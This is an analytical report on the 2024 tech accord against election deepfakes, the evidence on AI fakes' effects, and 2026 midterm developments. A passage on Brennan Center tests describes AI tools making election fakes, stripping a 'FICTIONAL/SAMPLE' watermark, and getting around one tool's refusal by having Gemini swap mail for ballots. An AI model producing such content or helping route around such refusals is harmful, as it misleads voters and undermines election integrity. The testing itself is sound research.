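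In August 2026, 18 lawmakers raised concerns about deepfakes on social media and Meta's rollback of election safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026). They also objected to reports that Meta had handed more of its risk reviews to AI systems. Mullin's office added that Meta had just launched, and quickly withdrawn, a tool that made deepfakes from users' likenesses without their consent. The lawmakers asked how Meta's staffing and budget for election integrity compared with those in 2020 and 2024.

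In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner wrote to 17 companies seeking new promises and cited the accord, according to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). He called voluntary efforts like the accord "imperfect" but said that they and state laws were among the few meaningful protections before the midterms. Eight of the 17 companies had never signed the accord: xAI, Cohere, Midjourney, Canva, Synthesia, Bluesky, Pinterest and Reddit.

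Warner's (2026) requests went well beyond the 2024 accord. He asked toolmakers to write labelling duties into their licence terms, share their classifiers with platforms and set up rapid-response channels for journalists who needed to authenticate a recording. He asked platforms to screen uploads for provenance signals and keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules. In June, civil society groups asked companies in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026) to commit to the accord again for "Future Elections".

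The Brennan Center now tested products in addition to reading reports. It ran a study between February and August 2026 and repeated the image prompts in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that six chatbots consistently declined to endorse false claims about rigged machines and mass voter fraud, even under pressure, though they made some small factual errors.

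The tests of images, audio and video went much worse. Every tool produced convincing false content, such as a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and a memo on federal letterhead that reported millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers showed these fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic, most answered wrongly, even about images they had made themselves. The researchers repeated that test after California's AI Transparency Act took effect and got the same result.

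One case shows why cooperation between companies matters. The researchers asked Runway, a media generator whose maker never signed the accord, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots. Runway produced the scene with ordinary mail instead of ballots. The researchers then uploaded that picture to Google's Gemini and asked it to replace the mail with ballots, which it did.

By October, some safeguards had weakened and others had improved. Gemini had stopped putting the visible watermark on its images that it used in the spring. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. ChatGPT had improved and answered election-fraud prompts with cartoons. OpenAI had also eliminated a difference between two versions of ChatGPT. In the first round, a slower version refused to remove a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" watermark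 from a fake government memo, while a faster one removed it on request.

If the accord had still been in force, only part of this would have counted against the companies. The fake executive order could mislead people about how to vote, but an unknown person at a drop box is a doubtful case. Google could also have argued that the accord calls for machine-readable marks, not visible ones. The tests are better evidence of how long voluntary safeguards last. Within six months, Google and Meta had each loosened a safeguard, while OpenAI had tightened its own.

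### Warner's charge of October 2026

Two weeks before the midterms, senior Democrats sent technology firms a letter accusing them of "backsliding" on election security, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*. The letter came from Warner, Senator Alex Padilla and Representatives Jim Himes and Joe Morelle. They urged the companies to "enhance--not reduce" their efforts in the final days, according to Targeted News Service. Published summaries of the letter mention false voting information, foreign influence and deceptive AI content, but not the accord.

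Warner was blunter on a call with Virginia reporters on 21 October. *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises* (Belmore, 2026) reported that Warner had sent a "fairly testy letter", probably the same one, to 25 of the largest technology companies. Warner, who was running for re-election, said the companies had promised to remove AI fakes about elections or mark them plainly, and had "hugely failed" to do so.

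Warner's criticism goes too far if it is read as a charge that the signatories broke the accord. They had promised only to seek out such fakes and address them appropriately, and only until the end of 2024. It is also unclear whether Warner was speaking only of signatories. The accord's 27 signatories have 25 separate owners, but they include Nota and Truepic, which few people would count among the largest technology companies.

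Warner's charge is easier to defend if he meant the companies' own rules. Meta, TikTok and YouTube said publicly in 2024 that they required labels on realistic AI content, and the 2025 audits suggest that platforms often failed to show those labels.

The companies could point to other work, though it did not address the complaint about labels. In October 2026, as Ahmed noted, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who tried to place almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. On election day, *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026) reported that leading AI developers had revived the war rooms used in earlier campaigns.

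Two House members, Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, had more success in getting replies to a bipartisan inquiry on a different subject. In May 2026 they asked seven AI companies how the companies would keep biased or inaccurate election information from voters, according to MeriTalk. After the companies answered, the two told federal agencies in a letter, published by Lawler's office, that industry could "curb certain abuses" but that the problem needed a coordinated public response.

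### What evidence would settle the question

Outsiders could have tested the first commitment themselves in late 2024 by making a few hundred images and clips with each signatory's public tools, checking the files for machine-readable marks, uploading them to each platform and counting the labels. The 2025 audits did part of this a year late. Nobody can now run the full test for 2024, because the companies have replaced or altered many of the tools.

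Detection and response are harder to assess because the best evidence is in the platforms' own records. An investigator would need to know how many election fakes each platform found or received reports about, how quickly it acted and what it did. Those records would omit fakes that nobody at the company noticed, so the investigator would have to compare them with a collection built by independent researchers. Because the companies promised only to "seek" to detect fakes, the investigator would also need figures on staff and spending. A platform that missed many fakes might still have kept its word if it had a large, well-funded team looking for them, but not if it had assigned nobody to the task.

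The commitment to assess models should be the simplest to check, since an investigator need only establish whether a company has a dated report on election risks. To check the commitment to cooperate, an investigator could ask for the warnings and technical signals that companies sent one another in 2024.

The Brennan Center recommended that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for audits, with a board of independent experts to supervise the auditors. That would not help verify what companies did in 2024, but Congress might. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) noted that Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas when they take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. It lists technology investigations that lawmakers have said they will pursue, including a category for platforms, privacy and elections. A committee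 could demand the 2024 moderation records and risk assessments if the companies have kept them.

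## Whether deceptive AI content affected the 2024 elections

How much deceptive AI content circulated in 2024, how it affected votes and how it affected trust are separate questions. Such content could have been common, or made voters less willing to believe genuine recordings, without changing any election result. There is much better evidence about the amount of content than about its effects on votes or trust.

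### Four well-known cases

The Slovak audio clip appeared two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. Both said it was fake, but Slovakia's quiet period just before voting made the clip harder to rebut. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's by about five percentage points, and some later accounts blamed the clip. Nobody has shown how many voters heard it or changed their minds because of it, and five points is a large margin to attribute to one recording.

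The fake Biden call reached up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024, according to Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of the think tank The Future of Free Speech. It urged them not to vote in the primary. A New Orleans street magician had made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who hired the magician, $6 million. New Hampshire also brought criminal charges, but a jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025. Biden won the primary easily on write-in votes, so the call did not change the winner, though it may have kept some people at home.

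Before the US presidential vote, analysts linked several false videos to a Russian network they call Storm-1516. In one, an actor claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run crash. Similar videos aimed to undermine trust in the vote in Pennsylvania and Georgia. US intelligence agencies found staged videos more often than AI in the foreign operations they flagged, although many people assumed that AI had made such material. The accord did not cover such staged videos.

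Of the four cases, only Romania's involved a court annulling a vote. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few had taken seriously, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled the round on 6 December, after the government released intelligence documents describing coordinated TikTok accounts and undeclared paid promotion. The judges mentioned the opaque use of AI among their reasons, but the case did not depend on a deepfake. The alleged manipulation mainly concerned how Georgescu's videos reached people, and the accord's definition does not cover secretly paid promotion of a genuine video.

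### How much there was

The most detailed review of individual cases is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections, sorted them by whether the maker meant to deceive, and estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI.

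Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no intent to deceive. Candidates or their supporters used AI to campaign in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed to intend only to improve the material. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces. The other 35 were political deceptions, in a year when much of the world voted.

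Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the deceptive items would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. They concluded that AI had given deceivers little that they lacked before. Their estimate is persuasive for single items like the Biden call, which was one fixed recording, but less so for someone who wants hundreds of versions in a week, because each extra version raises the cost of hired labour and adds little to the cost of AI.

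In the News Literacy Project's collection of false claims about the 2024 US election, cheapfakes appeared seven times as often as AI content. An Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheapfakes and conventional edits as deepfakes. In Bangladesh, the ratio was above 20 to one.

These collections contain only what journalists and fact-checkers noticed, so their small totals are minimums. They would omit a good fake that nobody questioned, as well as most material in private chats. WIRED's list also wrongly included a video made with a hired actor. The German Marshall Fund's separate list had 133 deepfakes, though it began in September 2023.

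Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, looked only for deceptive AI content that had gone viral. They confirmed 16 cases in the British general election of July 2024, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. This method works for finding large effects, since a fake that few people saw could not have changed a national result, but it would miss a fake that reached a few thousand voters in one marginal district.

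In December 2024, Nick Clegg of Meta said that ratings on AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up "less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation" on the company's platforms. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024), a year-end review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quoted the figure. The AI content was political, but the total included misinformation on every subject, so AI's share of political misinformation alone could have been higher. Meta reported the figure itself, and it depends on what the fact-checkers chose to examine and recognised as AI.

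Tuquero based the review on PolitiFact's own fact-checks and on interviews with academics. The viral falsehoods about vote counting, postal ballots and voting machines were mostly text posts, or videos and pictures taken out of context. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, who helped build a database of political deepfakes, said there had been no "massive eleventh hour campaign" to mislead voters about polling places. Satire was the most common purpose of the deepfakes in that database, followed by harming someone's reputation. The two biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about Haitian immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, spread without AI. People then used AI to make pictures illustrating the story about pets.

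Other researchers found much more AI content. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a global body of scientists, recorded 215 incidents of generative AI use in the 2024 elections and found at least one in about 80% of the countries that held competitive national votes. It judged most of the incidents harmful. The 80% figure shows how widely AI use had spread, but a country with one obscure clip counts as much toward it as a country with dozens of viral fakes.

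Chen and colleagues (2025) ran detection software on images in X posts about the US presidential election and estimated that about 12% of the images were AI-generated. About a tenth of users shared 80% of these AI images. The estimate doesn't measure how common deception was, because it covers every kind of AI image, including obvious jokes and flattering portraits. Detectors also mistake some real images for AI-generated ones, as in the later study of 12,977 US candidates.

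The figures from Meta and from Chen and colleagues can both be right. Chen's team counted AI pictures among all the election images in its X data, while Meta counted AI items among posts that fact-checkers had rated false. If most AI pictures were cartoons and fan art, few would need a fact-check. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study based partly on interviews with Indian political consultants and influencers, supports this explanation. The creators in the study mostly made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because a hidden fake could bring legal trouble and damage their reputation. Journalists and fact-checkers had expected more concealment.

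### Whether it changed votes

No researcher has identified a 2024 election that deceptive AI content decided. Calvet-Bademunt noted that the Turing Institute found no significant evidence that such content altered results in Britain, France or the European Parliament elections. Bruce Schneier of the Harvard Kennedy School said much the same about deepfakes worldwide in *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024). The Munich Security Conference reached a similar view in its analysis *AI-pocalypse Now?*, published that autumn before the US and Romanian votes, but warned against treating the threat as over.

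Most of these assessments are weak evidence that deceptive AI content had no effect. They involved looking for prominent fakes and considering whether a result seemed odd, and these methods could not have detected a fake that shifted half a percent of voters in a close race.

Research on persuasion, which *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews at length, gives a stronger reason to expect small effects. To change a vote, a fake must get someone's attention, persuade them, and keep them persuaded until they vote, and most attempts fail at one of these steps. Kalla and Broockman analyzed 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. Another experiment showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and found only small differences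 in turnout. An anonymous clip would usually achieve less than professional campaigns with large budgets.

Producing more false stories also has a limited effect because the people who consume most political misinformation tend to seek it out and already agree with it. Better fakes therefore often reach voters who have already made up their minds. *Don't Panic (Yet)* adds that people judge a video more by who shares it, such as the BBC or a stranger, than by its visual quality.

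The experiments in this research mostly tested ordinary persuasion, such as ads that voters know to be ads, rather than the deceptive content that the accord mainly addressed. A forged recording of a candidate confessing to a crime, or a false notice that polling day has moved, gives voters false information that they may need to believe for only a day for it to work. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI content could matter more where voters have little other information, which may be more true of local races than presidential ones.

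Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted the Biden call's effect because, they argued, a recipient had to believe that the president was personally phoning to discourage them from voting. That seems too strict, since American politicians often record messages for automated calls and a listener only had to believe the recording was genuine. Kapoor and Narayanan's broader doubt is fair, because nobody knows how many listeners believed it.

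### Whether it harmed trust

The Brennan Center has argued that the damage from deceptive AI content may be gradual. On this view, each fake makes people slightly less sure of what they see, and this doubt builds up over several elections, even if no single result changes. An interviewee in a report by Michigan Public (2024) described "a general polluting of the information ecosystem where people just started to give up".

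The clearest 2024 evidence concerns genuine material that politicians dismissed as AI. Researchers call the advantage politicians gain from this the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump said AI had produced the crowd at a Harris rally. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that thousands of people had been there and that journalists took their own photographs. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI after CNN linked him to offensive posts on a pornography forum. An expert told a local television station that what Robinson described would be "nearly impossible".

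These cases show that politicians used the excuse, but not that voters accepted it, and Robinson lost heavily. They also involved no deceptive fake, which makes them harder for the accord to address. Its signatories promised to certify genuine media as well as label artificial media, and a signed photograph could help rebut a false claim that it is fake. But labeling AI pictures does little to show that a photograph without credentials is real.

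Warnings about AI may cause some of the same harm. A meta-analysis cited by Simon and Altay, with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, found that people are good at telling true news from false, and that they more often err by doubting true news than by believing false news. Another campaign about deepfakes could increase doubt among people who are already too skeptical. A writer in The New Republic asked whether the larger threat was "all of the attention surrounding" AI, and cited the accord as an example. Public awareness campaigns under the accord's eighth commitment risk adding to people's doubt about true news if they teach only suspicion.

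Polls show widespread worry about AI and elections, but that worry predates most of the 2024 votes and has many causes. To attribute a loss of trust to deepfakes, researchers would have to separate the effect of deepfakes from that of politicians' lies, partisan news and years of attacks on election officials. Nobody has done that for 2024, so the Brennan Center's argument is plausible but untested.

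### Whether the accord deserves credit

Some experts gave the companies part of the credit for the quiet outcome. Schiff told Tuquero that deepfake detection, public-awareness work and outright bans "all mattered". The US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center offered some support for this view in September 2024, when it listed the restrictions built into AI tools, detection and the difficulty of reaching the right audience among the obstacles foreign actors would have to overcome.

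OpenAI said that in the month before the US election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Harris, Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates. Meta reported refusals on a similar scale by Meta AI. These safeguards clearly had some effect, and some of the refused images would have been deceptive.

But the 250,000 refused requests cannot all be counted as prevented fakes, because one person may have tried the same prompt ten times, and many users probably wanted a joke or a birthday card. OpenAI published no breakdown by purpose. The accord also does not require such refusals, and OpenAI had already announced in January 2024, a month before Munich, that DALL·E would decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates.

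People whose requests ChatGPT refused could use other tools. Midjourney had not signed the accord and did badly in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test that spring. People with a suitable computer could run an open model, and from August X's paying users could make realistic pictures of candidates with Grok. People could also mislead viewers without AI by slowing down a real video, as in a widely shared clip of Harris. ChatGPT's refusals may have added some effort for casual users but very little for determined ones.

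Grok's release was also a rough test of company safeguards. If AI fakes could easily have swung the election and company restrictions prevented it, then releasing a loosely restricted image generator on a major political platform three months before the vote should have caused visible trouble. People used Grok to make many pictures, but no one has shown that these changed the result. This suggests that the restrictions were not the main reason AI fakes had little effect, although Grok is only one case and at that point made still images, not cloned voices.

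There is no similar group of elections without the accord to compare against, because the large signatories offered their products in most of the countries that voted. Comparing 2024 with earlier years does not help much either, because similar fears about deepfakes before the 2020 US election did not come true, and there was no accord then. In 2024, 16 US states also passed laws on AI in elections, regulators acted against robocalls, and the press covered deepfakes constantly, any of which could have discouraged people from making deceptive content.

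The accord may have helped in small ways, for instance by prompting a platform to write a policy sooner. It is hard to credit the accord with more, because if deceptive AI content had little power over votes to begin with, the accord did not have much to prevent.

### What the 2026 midterms add

AI was far more common in political advertising in 2026 than in 2024. Campaigns and outside groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups placed 90% of the ads.

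Most of that growth came late. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, according to its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). By October it had found 220 ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. The project called even that total "almost certainly" too low, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). Researchers were probably looking harder by 2026 than in 2024, so the true growth may be smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still very large.

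The totals include material that nobody would mistake for a recording. One ad showed James Fishback, a Republican who ran in Florida's primary for governor, hosting Iranian leaders as they attacked a Star of David with scimitars. Other ads were closer to the deceptive content the accord addresses. One depicted Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that a conservative non-profit in Texas ran several AI ads that distorted the Senate candidate's words and positions. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in October that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

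These figures indicate that many campaigns had barely started using AI in 2024, which weakens the view that they had tried it and found it useless. They do not show that AI ads win votes. Republican-affiliated groups ran most of the AI ads and Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but Republican candidates might have done worse without the ads. The earlier research on political advertising suggests small effects, but whether that holds for ads with invented footage remains untested.

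Concern about trust has grown as spending has increased. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) cites experts who said voters might begin to doubt real footage as well as fall for fakes. Official campaign ads that show AI-generated versions of opponents give voters more reason for that doubt than they had in 2024.

### The data that would answer these questions

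To measure the amount of deceptive content, researchers would need a random sample of election posts from each platform, weighted by how many people saw them. Coders could then judge which posts were deceptive and which used AI, and compare deepfakes with cheapfakes by the same measure. Lists of known incidents cannot provide this measurement because they are compiled from cases that drew attention. Platforms hold the viewing figures, and few outsiders can get them.

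The effect on votes is hardest to measure because researchers cannot ethically deceive voters as an experiment. They can partly get around this by studying past incidents. An investigator with the list of phone numbers that received the fake Biden call could match it to New Hampshire's records of who voted, then compare turnout with that of similar voters who did not receive the call. With close to 20,000 recipients and a well-matched comparison group, a fall of one percentage point should be detectable. For the 2026 ads, researchers could compare neighbouring areas where television viewers saw very different numbers of them.

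Measuring changes in trust would require surveying the same people repeatedly over several elections. Interviewers would show them genuine and fake footage and record how often they rejected the genuine clips. To judge safeguards like OpenAI's, researchers would also need to know what people did after a tool refused to make an image, including how many got it from another tool.
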